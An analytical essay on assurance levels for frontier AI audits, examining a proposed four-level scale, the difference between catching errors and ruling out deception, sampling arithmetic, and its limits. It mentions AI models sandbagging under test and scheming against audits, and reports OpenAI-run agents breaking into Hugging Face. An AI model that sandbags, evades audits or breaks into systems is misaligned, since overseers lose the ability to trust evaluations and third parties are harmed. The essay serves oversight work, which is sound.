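# Assurance levels for AI audits: from detecting errors to ruling out deception

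## What an audit's assurance level means, and why deception is harder to rule out than error

In an AI audit, a qualified outside party systematically checks whether an AI company's claims are true and whether the company meets a given standard. The companies discussed here develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the most capable ones. An assurance level is the auditor's stated confidence in its conclusion. Auditors in other industries already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. AI auditing is newer, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found no widely adopted norms for it as of January 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a few weeks of testing to continuous verification designed to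 withstand deception.

Readers need a stated assurance level because outside assessments vary so much in thoroughness. Developers increasingly use external test results to argue that a model is safe enough to release, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Yet outside testers often get restricted access to the model, little technical information, and days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a private evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A report can conclude "we found no serious problems" after a week of testing or a year of inspection, but the conclusion is much better supported after the year of inspection.

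### The parties and the claim

Suppose a developer states that its new model cannot help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack. A real developer would word the claim more cautiously. The developer is the auditee, and the outside firm that examines the claim is the auditor. A relying party is anyone who acts on the result, such as a bank that wants to build the model into its software, an insurer setting a premium, a regulator, or a foreign government that wants to know whether the developer is keeping to an agreement.

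The relying party usually sees none of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that much of it is confidential for good reason and that the rest takes an expert to interpret. The relying party receives a conclusion and, if the auditor is candid, an account of how much work supports it.

Brundage and colleagues divide the auditor's task into verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) and evaluation (measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company). The cyberattack claim calls for verification. An audit also needs evaluation against a standard, because a company can make claims so weak that confirming them achieves nothing, such as saying only that it thought about safety before release.

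The word "cannot" in the developer's claim allows no exceptions. The sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for their lowest assurance level is much weaker. After a three-week evaluation through an API (the interface through which software sends queries to a model), their imaginary auditor reports that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This covers only three weeks and one way of accessing the model. Finding no evidence of a capability is different from showing that the model lacks it, and "reliably" leaves open that the model helped once or twice. If a relying party takes such a sentence as confirmation of "cannot", that is an example of what auditors call the expectations gap, the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job the auditor took on.

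The wording of a claim also determines which facts are material, meaning important enough to change the decision of someone relying on the audit. One successful attack in a thousand attempts refutes a claim that something "cannot" happen, but it may not refute a claim that it "cannot reliably" happen. An auditor would do well to resolve that question before testing starts.

### Accepting a statement or obtaining evidence

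An auditor can respond to the developer's claim by accepting a representation or by obtaining direct evidence. A representation is a formal statement by company staff that the auditor takes as true without checking. For example, the head of security might sign a letter stating that the company tested the model for cyberattack capability, that the model failed every test, and that the version offered to the auditor is the one customers will get. Direct evidence is evidence the auditor produces or collects itself, without depending on the company's word. For example, the auditor might write its own set of attack problems, keep them secret from the developer, and run them on the model.

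Financial auditors have long ranked these sources. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of public companies in the United States, does so in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. Under the standard, evidence an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone. Asking company staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. The standard also says that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If one manager's assurance about the cyber tests is weak evidence, the same assurance from ten managers who all read the same internal summary is hardly stronger.

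Most evidence falls between a signed letter from the developer and an independent experiment. The developer's test logs are company documents, but the auditor reads them directly. The auditor can also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, which accountants call reperformance. Even an auditor's own experiment may rest on an unstated claim by the company, since someone there set up the connection and told the auditor which model it was testing. The results are direct evidence about the model tested, but until the auditor confirms that this model matches the one on sale, it is relying on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues introduce that confirmation only at the second of their four levels.

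Representations are still useful, because no auditor can check everything and a signed statement at least records what the company has claimed. The auditor must tell the relying party which parts of the conclusion depend on such statements.

### Confidence is not safety

An audit's assurance level measures the auditor's confidence in a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is favourable. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. They explain that their own examples are nearly all favourable because auditor and auditee work together, and the company can often repair a fault before the results appear. That explanation is fair, but if the public only ever sees high levels attached to good news, it will start to read the level as a safety rating.

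For the cyberattack claim, a favourable conclusion also takes more work than an unfavourable one. To show that the model can help with an attack, the auditor needs only one demonstration, repeated to rule out a fluke or a faulty test. Three days may be enough for this. Showing that the model cannot help requires ruling out every way in which it might, and the model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. A short, shallow audit can therefore support an unfavourable conclusion very firmly but a favourable one only tentatively. Most of the difficulties discussed below concern favourable conclusions.

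Confidence also applies only to the specific conclusion the auditor reached. Brundage and colleagues use the term abstraction error for a wrong conclusion about a company drawn from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, an auditor may establish beyond reasonable doubt that the public version of a model refuses to write attack code. But the company may also run an internal version without those refusals. It may have put the same model into an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks, where requests that look harmless one by one add up to an attack. A thief who copies the model can also run it without the developer's filters. In each case the finding about the public version is still true, but a relying party would be wrong to conclude that the company poses no cyber risk.

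### What the auditor can see

The access a company grants determines how far an auditor can go beyond the company's own statements. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, three of which they take from software testing.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the system and study the outputs. For the cyberattack claim, the auditor would ask the model to find and exploit flaws in practice software and count the successes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes this access as the minimum that any audit should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, requires no knowledge of its inner workings, and makes tests easy to repeat. Black-box results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice only if the system tested is the one in use, with the same settings, and it behaves under test as it does elsewhere,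 so the paper's claim that they are guaranteed to be faithful is too strong.

Gray-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. The auditor may see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or some of its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, the probabilities can indicate how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

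White-box access gives an auditor full access to the model, including its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), all its activations, and its gradients, which express how the output would change if the numbers inside the model changed. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, for example on attack problems to see whether it has a dormant ability. Casper and colleagues describe a variant, "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights. This helps developers who fear theft.

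Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model: documentation, source code, training data, deployment details, the company's internal test results, logs and interviews with staff. It is independent of the other three kinds of access. An auditor who has all the model's weights but no documents still cannot judge how the company chose its cyber tests, or learn that an engineer objected to them.

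Papers use these access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count training data as outside-the-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put it under white-box access in their glossary. Brundage and colleagues also class a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, as gray-box material, whereas Charnock and colleagues say it sometimes comes with black-box access. A relying party should therefore look for the list of what the auditor could open, query and change.

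Charnock and colleagues separate three things that are often grouped together as "access": access to the model, information about it, and time. They grade the combinations from AL1 to AL3. Despite the similar abbreviation, these grades are not assurance levels. They describe what the evaluator has to work with, and a high grade does not guarantee high assurance. An auditor who receives the weights on Monday and must report on Friday has excellent access to the model but may not have time to reach a confident conclusion.

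### Honest error, subtle error and deception

Suppose the developer's claim is false and the model can help with a novel attack. The false claim may have arisen in several ways, and the auditor would need to do very different work depending on which one occurred.

The developer may have made an honest error. For example, the script that tallied the test results might have counted a few successful attacks as failures. Anyone who opens one of those records will see a successful attack labeled as a failure.

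A subtle error is also unintended, but ordinary checks miss it even when applied in the right place. For example, the test machine might lack a tool that the attack requires, so the model fails for a reason unrelated to its ability. The record would accurately show that the model failed, but to notice the problem, the auditor has to rebuild the test or know from experience that such attempts normally go differently.

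In deception, the company knows about the success and hides it. Staff change the label, delete the record, give the auditor a weaker version of the model, or say nothing about a second version that performed better. Deception includes selective disclosure, in which every statement is true but the overall account is misleading.

Accounting standards draw the line between error and fraud at the same point. *ISA (Ireland) 240 (Updated October 2024)* (2024), issued by IAASA, Ireland's supervisor of auditors, distinguishes them by whether the action behind a misstatement is intentional and involves deception. This distinction has practical consequences for the auditor. A mistake in the tally script stays where it is regardless of which records the auditor picks, but a person who wants to hide a result finds out, or guesses, where the auditor will look and puts the result somewhere else.

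The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which issues the corresponding standard in the UK, lists the usual means of concealing fraud: forgery, deliberate failure to record transactions, false statements to the auditor, and collusion, which makes the others harder to detect. In an older edition, the FRC said that the risk of missing fraud is higher than the risk of missing error. In a later edition, it said only that the risk may be higher, where the fraud involved a sophisticated and carefully organised scheme. The more cautious wording seems right, because a clumsy forgery is easier to spot than an error such as a missing tool on a test machine. But an auditor cannot count on a forgery being clumsy.

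The auditor sees a discrepancy first and has to infer the intent. A developer that ran very few cyber tests may have been careless, or may have preferred not to know what more tests would show. The auditor's inference affects how far they can trust the other records. If a faulty script mislabelled one record, the script needs to be corrected and the records recounted, but if somebody relabelled it on purpose, every other record that person could have changed is also in doubt.

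Some researchers worry that the AI system itself could deceive auditors by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability when it is under test. If the model in the example did this, the developer would be sincere and its logs would be genuine and complete, but the claim would still be false. On the company's side, this would be a subtle error caused by the model's conduct. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI systems capable of very sophisticated scheming to undermine an audit seemed to be at least a few months off, a period that has now passed, and that auditors would eventually have to rule out deception "by human or machine".

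The remedies also differ. An auditor who suspects the company needs to know whether its records are genuine, while one who suspects the model needs other ways to draw out its ability, such as fine-tuning it or examining its internal states. Charnock and colleagues note that the model's chain of thought can help distinguish apparent underperformance from a true limit. From here on, "deception" on its own means deception by the company.

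### The difference in numbers

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much these cases differ.

Let the developer support its claim with a large set of records, one for each cyber test, and let a share *p* of them be wrong at random. The auditor draws *n* records at random and checks each. A single check misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* checks miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one wrong record is therefore

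1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong record, an auditor must check a random sample of *n* records, where *n* is at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) and *p* is the fraction of records that are wrong. If 5% of the records are wrong, the auditor needs 59 checks. If 1% are wrong, the auditor needs 299. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by *p*.

The formula does not include the size of the archive. As long as the archive is large, 59 checks provide the same assurance for a million records as for ten thousand, which makes auditing by sample affordable. However, the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, says that every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected. An auditor who checks only the records that the company chooses to provide therefore cannot use the formula.

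Subtle errors take more checks to detect. Suppose again that 5% of the records are wrong, but that the auditor recognises a wrong record only one time in five. Each check then finds an error with probability 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, so the auditor needs 299 checks instead of 59.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the problem. An auditor who does not know that the attack requires a certain tool will fail to notice that the tool is missing, in the three-hundredth record as well as the first. The PCAOB's sampling standard states that examining every document does not help an auditor who fails to recognise the misstatements in them. A better check would help, such as having a second team rebuild the tests from scratch.

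Now suppose the company is deceptive. Only one of its 1,000 records shows the model carrying out a novel attack, and staff rewrite that record as a failure. If the auditor draws *n* different records at random, the chance of including the false one is *n*/1,000, so a 95% chance requires checking 950 records. The 59 checks that were enough for a 5% error rate would catch the forgery about 6% of the time, and 299 checks would catch it about 30% of the time.

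That assumes the auditor recognises the forgery when it sees it. If the forgery is good enough to fool the auditor four times out of five, then even reading all 1,000 records gives only a 20% chance of discovery, and the auditor can't improve those odds by sampling more. It would be simpler for the company to remove the record and hand over the other 999, all of them genuine, in which case no sample could contain the missing one.

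| What is wrong with the records | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| Honest error in 5% of records | 59 |
| Honest error in 1% of records | 299 |
| Subtle error in 5% of records, recognised one time in five | 299 |
| One record in 1,000 falsified, recognised on sight | 950 |
| One record in 1,000 falsified, recognised one time in five | Out of reach: checking all 1,000 gives 20% |
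| One record withheld from the set | Out of reach: the chance is zero |

If an auditor starts with even odds that the archive is in order or that 5% of it is wrong, 59 clean checks reduce the probability that 5% is wrong from 50% to just under 5%. If the even odds are instead between an honest company and one that has removed a single damaging record, the checks don't change the probability of concealment, because the auditor would see clean records in either case. That probability is still 50% after 59 checks, or after all 999. An assurance level that reflected only the number of checks would rise even though the auditor had learned nothing about whether the company removed a record.

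### Authentic and complete

The zero in the last row is artificial, because real concealment leaves traces, and the auditor should look where those traces would appear. The PCAOB's sampling standard explains that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and must instead sample from a source in which the omitted items would appear. To find sales that a firm never booked, for example, the auditor starts from the shipping documents. For an AI developer, the nearest counterpart is the use of computing power, because a test run that left no record in the archive still occupied machines for a time. Tools for tracing this use exist in various states of readiness. They can help detect runs missing from the archive, which sampling the archive cannot do.

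To rule out deception, an auditor therefore needs proof that the evidence is authentic and complete, which ruling out honest error does not require. Authentic evidence is the unaltered record of what the test produced, and the model tested is the one on sale. Complete evidence has nothing material withheld. The PCAOB's evidence standard has milder versions of both requirements. It requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces, or the controls over them. But it does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents unless something suggests that a document may not be genuine, and a careful forger avoids leaving such signs.

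Proving that records are authentic doesn't prove that they are complete, or vice versa. In the example, the 999 records were authentic but incomplete, while the set of 1,000 was complete but had one rewritten entry. If the developer's machines attached a tamper-proof signature to every record as they wrote it, the signatures would reveal the rewriting, but not a test that staff ran on a different machine.

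Completeness is the harder of the two, because the auditor must establish that something does not exist. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and note that the missing thing can be as small as one disabled safety feature or a USB stick used to carry a model's weights out of a data centre. They also say that an auditor who analyses one AI system in isolation would find it difficult or impossible to reach high confidence about the company as a whole. In the cyberattack case, the auditor would have to account for tests that the developer ran but did not report, and for versions of the model that it never offered for testing.

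## The case for four levels of AI audit

Few of those who rely on an AI audit need the auditor to account for every unreported test and every model version that the developer kept to itself. A bank that wants a chatbot for its website can accept some doubt about the developer's research models. A government that has agreed to restrain its own AI companies if a rival government does the same can accept much less doubt about the rival's companies. Brundage and colleagues base their proposal on this difference. They argue that a single standard would make audits either too weak for the most demanding uses or too burdensome for uses where a lighter check would do.

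The best argument for the proposed menu of four AI Assurance Levels is that naming a level is a short way to state which assumptions an audit left untested. Every audit rests on some assumptions, for instance that the company supplied the right model or that its staff answered questions truthfully, and an auditor with limited time cannot test them all. Once the relying party knows the level, it can decide whether to make the same assumptions. A bank may be content to assume that the developer is not lying, while a government unwilling to assume this can set aside a report that depends on it without having to study the evidence.

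Levels also help people put more effort into audits where mistakes would do more harm. Brundage and colleagues consider a lower level adequate where a wrong conclusion would do little harm, and a higher one appropriate where the risk is severe or the company has strong incentives to cut corners.

The four levels extend to ruling out deception because some companies may cheat. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars ran cleanly only when their software recognised an emissions test. An inspector who assumes that the manufacturer is honest can use such a test to catch a faulty exhaust filter, but would pass all the rigged cars.

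### Who proposed the levels

Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, where he led the policy research and "AGI readiness" (preparation for AI with human-like general abilities) teams. He left in October 2024. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, quotes him as saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" on working with outside experts.

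In 2025 Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that launched publicly in January 2026 alongside *Frontier AI Auditing*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that wants to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. It does not aim to become an audit firm, although it runs pilots to show what is possible. At launch it had raised $7.5 million towards a $13 million goal, which would pay for 14 staff over two years.

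According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from several of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also takes donations from the companies' non-executive employees and from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer with a commercial interest in the spread of audits.

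The paper has 48 authors. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a commentary on the launch, says they come from 28 institutions, including MIT, Stanford and Apollo Research. Authorship did not imply endorsement of every claim, so the list does not show that all 48 agree on, say, a particular forecast date. Organisations such as Apollo Research would also gain work if audits became common, so their staff have an interest in the proposal as well as the experience to write it.

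### Right about a part, wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues make the company, rather than a single model, the main object of an audit because of the danger of abstraction errors. They describe four ways these errors arise.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. A frontier developer keeps many systems at once, including snapshots from different stages of training, unreleased research models, preview builds for partners, versions for a single customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

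Configuration drift happens when the system around a model changes but the model itself does not. Developers set the standing instructions, filters, tools, memory and rate limits separately from the model's weights, and they can route different users to different models. If a company relaxes one filter, or tries new routing on some users at certain hours, the auditor's results may no longer describe the system in use.

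Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A user who splits a harmful task across several chats may get help that the model would have refused if asked to do the whole task at once. Conversely, an auditor who examines a model in isolation may overestimate its danger if the company has strong controls around it.

A boundary mismatch occurs when an auditor reports good security because the company guards its public API well, even though the machines that hold the weights or the training code are easier to break into. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

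To avoid these errors, the lead auditor has to combine evidence about the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware and how it is used, and governance, meaning who decides what and whether staff follow the rules. Each kind of evidence helps the auditor judge the others. For example, if a company cannot account for its computing power, it either does not understand its activities or is hiding some of them.

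### What the auditor does at each level

At AAL-1 (limited assurance), a single organisation or small team examines one AI system, usually for a few weeks and at most a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model through an API, reads its chain of thought and the probabilities behind its answers, and can switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, including the chain of thought. The company also supplies an overview of its safety measures, an organisation chart, a limited number of internal documents, and written representations on matters such as how it trained the model. The auditor runs its own private tests for dangerous capabilities, does some red-teaming (attacking the system as a malicious user would) and interviews key staff about who reports to whom.

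An auditor working this way can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, safety measures that fail in basic ways, and glaring contradictions between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor will not find an ability that takes skilled work to draw out, a policy that staff ignore, an undisclosed system or training run, or anything the company hides on purpose. The auditor takes the company's representations largely at face value and needs to make only the usual conflict-of-interest disclosures.

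Brundage and colleagues admit that some standards in other fields would not recognise an AAL-1 engagement as an audit. They include the level because it still provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment. In one of their examples of early AAL-1 work, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Kahn likewise compares AAL-1 to the outside testing that AI companies already commission.

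The main difference at AAL-2, moderate assurance, is that the auditor bases its conclusions mostly on direct evidence, which it gathers over several months or longer. It still uses the company's documents as a guide. The auditor has gray-box access to the key systems and can remove any safety measure to see how the model behaves without it. It reads samples of the training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, accounts of past incidents, and the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

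With this material, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for sandbagging, and compares a statistical signature of the model it tested with that of the model on sale. It also checks the release checklists and decision records against accounts from staff in safety, security, policy and product. In the sample conclusion for this level, the auditor reports that it reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company followed its release gate (the checks a model must pass before launch) for one deployment.

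An AAL-2 audit will expose negligence, cherry-picked results and elementary security failures. The auditor still misses problems in the areas it did not sample, as well as sophisticated fraud, long-running concealment and undisclosed "shadow" systems. It assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

The rules on independence are stricter as well. Staff who leave the company must wait before auditing it, and the auditor must not depend too heavily on one client's fees and must disclose the terms of the engagement. A lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit and can bring in specialists. Brundage and colleagues also want these firms to be accredited, but this part of the definition depended on an accreditation programme that did not yet exist, and they recommend that the field create one.

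At AAL-3, high assurance, the audit covers everything the company does. The lead auditor stays for years and works with many subcontractors. It has white-box access to every model, as well as access to the training data and detailed logs, and it continuously monitors internal messages about safety and security. It also has the authority to examine any system, process or decision. It reviews training runs, launches and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, and automated tools monitor the models' behaviour and the use of computing power. It directly verifies every material part of the safety case.

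Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-3 auditor to detect most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs if its compute accounting (tracking how the company used its computing power) is good enough. They also assume that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Concealment could still succeed if the company corrupted the monitoring, several parties colluded, or someone tampered with the chips before they reached the data centre. To protect the auditors' independence, someone other than the auditee must pay them, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. Even so, Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

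AAL-4 is for that sceptical party. It provides "very high assurance", a term with no established definition in the auditing literature, so Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control and call the level "treaty-grade". One intended use is to check whether the United States and China are keeping to shared safety standards. Several teams, chosen independently by different parties and sharing no dependencies, monitor the company continuously and inspect its buildings without warning. They offer rewards to whistleblowers, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and attack their own verification system to find its weaknesses. They also use hardware attestation (signed reports from chips about what they are running) and logs that show whether they have been altered.

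The aim is to notice any serious violation before it can do significant harm, including fairly small hidden training runs, copies of a system without its safeguards, and selective disclosure. Governments would probably have to take part, because the work requires legal authority and access to national security information. Some auditors might need security clearances, and the teams might have to represent several countries. Auditors would still miss evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet and attacks on unknown flaws in long-trusted cryptography.

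| Level | Duration | Access to the AI systems | Who audits | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system | One organisation or small team | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box, key systems | Accredited firm, with specialists | The sample is typical and the company is not deceiving it |
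| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box, all models | Several accredited firms under an oversight body | Monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | White-box, with proof that records are genuine | Several independent teams, probably with governments | Nobody has a wholly new method of evasion, and the cryptography holds |

Auditors can avoid more of the four abstraction errors at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor can avoid mistaking the bare model for the whole system, because it can test with the classifiers on and off, but it learns almost nothing about the company's other systems. Brundage and colleagues say the AAL-2 auditor can rule out some configuration drift, since it checks that the model it examined is the one in use. It also sees more of the safety measures and security, so it should find some unsafe combinations and weak boundaries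 in the parts it examines. Portfolio blindness remains a serious risk until AAL-3, when the auditor can examine every system. At AAL-4, few sources of abstraction error should remain likely enough to matter, and the auditors monitor those closely.

### Why conclusions expire

An audit finding applies to the company as it was at the time of the audit. If a developer gives its chatbot a web-browsing tool the day after the auditor's report appears, the model's weights are the same, but the auditor's tests did not cover what the model does with a browser.

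Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until reviewing the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if its activities change so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

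The auditor also has to check different things at different intervals. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year may be enough. Training runs, launches and incidents need a review when they happen. Filters and API behaviour can change within hours, so only automated monitoring can keep up.

Accountants can express materiality as a sum of money, but nobody has yet agreed how large a change to an AI system must be before the auditor has to return. An AAL-1 auditor has usually left by the time a change happens and depends on the company to report it, which means relying on another representation. An AAL-2 auditor does limited continuous monitoring, and certificates degrade automatically only from AAL-3 upwards. AAL-1 conclusions therefore stay valid for the shortest time, and the auditor is least able to find out when they have lapsed. A fixed expiry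 date, which Brundage and colleagues allow as an alternative, would suit AAL-1 better than a promise to report changes.

### One claim at four levels

The claim "we have made no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" is a good test of the scale, because such a run could produce a powerful model that no auditor has seen. The parties would first have to agree whether size, meaning the amount of computation, is added up across successive runs on the same model. Otherwise a company could exceed the limit over several smaller runs and still call its statement true. With that settled, an auditor who had found nothing wrong could honestly write the following.

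| Level | What the auditor could honestly write |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company states that it made no such run. We did not check this. |
| AAL-2 | The computing records we sampled show no such run. We assumed that they were typical and that the company was not hiding one. |
| AAL-3 | We accounted for the company's known computing power and found no such run. This depends on our monitoring having worked and on no outside party having helped to conceal one. |
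| AAL-4 | No such run took place, unless someone evaded our checks by a method unknown to the people who designed them. |

Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 hardly helps with this claim, even though the auditor works for much longer. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors at neither level can detect undisclosed training runs, and a company that hid a run would presumably leave it out of the records it handed over. AAL-3 helps much more because the auditor tracks the machines themselves. For a claim such as "we followed our own release rules", the large gain comes at AAL-2, where the auditor can compare the rules with decision records and interviews. A relying party should therefore decide which claim matters to it before asking for a level.

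The agreed size also determines how complete the accounting at AAL-3 must be. If the company's machines could do 100 runs of that size in a year, the auditor would have to account for more than 99% of the capacity to rule out even one. If the parties set the limit at a tenth of that size, the auditor would have to account for more than 99.9%. The auditor must also know which machines exist. A company that trained a model on chips rented in a partner's name could present perfect accounts for its own data centres, and an AAL-3 auditor may miss this sort of collusion.

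### The recommended levels and the forecast dates

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that the advanced group might, for example, consist of companies that had, within the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They leave open who should go beyond AAL-2. Higher levels cost more, and Brundage and colleagues expect the right level to change as AI systems become more capable and pilots show what works. They want the leading companies to start those pilots early, so that the higher levels are ready before anyone needs them.

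In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They gave "possibly early 2027" for AAL-3 and "possibly late 2027" for AAL-4, in both cases only if significant investment began soon. These dates were bold, since the paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. Because the forecasts depend on investment, it is also hard to say what would count as a missed one.

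Both recommended levels assume that the company is not deceiving the auditor, so a company determined to cheat could pass the audits proposed for every frontier developer in the near term. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, and an audit that catches carelessness is worth having. But a government or insurer that adopts the recommendation should not describe these audits as protection against fraud.

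### Weaknesses in the design

Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and want a body modelled on the PCAOB to specify them more rigorously. In his launch essay, Brundage says the paper provides only a vision and auditors need much more detail. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, which Brundage regards as an early "bronze standard" on the way to a gold one. Practical questions remain open, such as whether auditors should discuss training methods only on company premises and work on company laptops. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* adds that AVERI leaves open who will perform the audits and on what basis.

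The January definitions were apparently still current in autumn 2026. MINT Research described AVERI's framework in August using the same four levels, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cited AAL-1 to AAL-4 in October without mentioning a revision.

A more basic difficulty is that one scale combines time, access, method and independence, and a real audit can rank high on one and low on another. In AVERI's own pilot of August 2026, as MINT Research describe it, AVERI tested Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a sealed computing environment that hid the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI. The two sides relied on hardware attestation, which Brundage and colleagues list as an AAL-4 method. AVERI took no payment, which comes close to the AAL-3 rule, although it accepts API credits from Google DeepMind. But the pilot tested one small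 model's answers, not how Google manages risk, and AVERI accepted that nobody could inspect all the code. On access and scope it would rank as AAL-1 at most.

An investigation the same month mixed features of the levels differently. AI agents that OpenAI was running had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. They saw far more internal evidence about the incident than an AAL-1 auditor normally would, but had far less time than AAL-2 requires. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose during training, which an AAL-3 auditor could have investigated. They did not need to state a level because they were investigating an incident, but an auditor with a similar arrangement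 would struggle to choose one.

If each of the four features can have any of four grades, there are 256 possible combinations. The scale defines four of them and gives no rule for the rest. One remedy would be to grade the features separately and let the lowest grade set the overall level. Relying parties who cannot judge the evidence would still have a single label to use, and an auditor could not use impressive technology to make up for a short visit. Brundage and colleagues already ask for part of this, since they want every report to state its scope, its exclusions and the auditor's reasoning beside the level.

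The scale also conflates the work put into an audit with the confidence that results. Brundage and colleagues say that a level describes how confident the auditor is, but they define the levels largely by duration, access and methods. An auditor can prove within three weeks that a model writes working attack code, yet the report would still carry the label "limited assurance". Another auditor might spend years inside a company with full access and still find the evidence on some question ambiguous. The levels also have no stated probabilities. The closest is the description of an AAL-3 conclusion as "highly likely to be true", which two careful auditors could interpret quite differently.

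Brundage and colleagues say that the higher levels should ultimately give enough confidence to rule out deception, and that AAL-4 conclusions can hold even against well-resourced actors who take every opportunity to cheat. They also say that an AAL-4 auditor cannot detect completely novel evasion techniques. These statements are compatible only if "rule out" refers to the methods of deception that the designers have imagined. They concede that no verification offers absolute guarantees, but describe the remaining sources of error as very tightly circumscribed. That is harder to accept, because a red team can test how often a known trick works but has no such figures for one that nobody has thought of. Their sample AAL-4 conclusion confirms compliance "even accounting for potential evasion attempts", and it should specify that this covers only known techniques.

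*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that no existing audit proposal, including this four-level one, covers what the people involved understand. From AAL-2 upwards, the auditor interviews staff about how they make decisions, but the definitions do not require the auditor to check whether staff understand the work they approve. If AI systems do much of a company's research, a manager could honestly sign a representation about a training method that nobody at the company understands, and an AAL-1 auditor would probably accept it.

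## The case for auditing that presumes the company is honest

Accepting a manager's signature without testing it can be sensible. On a long-standing view, an auditor should check a company's claims carefully and pursue anything that looks wrong, but should not undertake to expose a determined liar. The English Court of Appeal took this view in 1896 in a case about the auditors of the Kingston Cotton Mill Company. The mill's manager had exaggerated the stock of cotton and yarn for years, and the auditors had accepted his certificates of how much there was. Lord Justice Lopes called an auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and the court decided that the auditors were not liable.

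Modern auditors must go further and apply professional scepticism, which American standards long described as assuming neither that managers are dishonest nor that their honesty is beyond question. "Presuming honesty" is therefore shorthand for starting from the company's own records and staff, treating them as genuine until something suggests otherwise, and testing whether they support the claim.

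### Cooperation, cost and punishment

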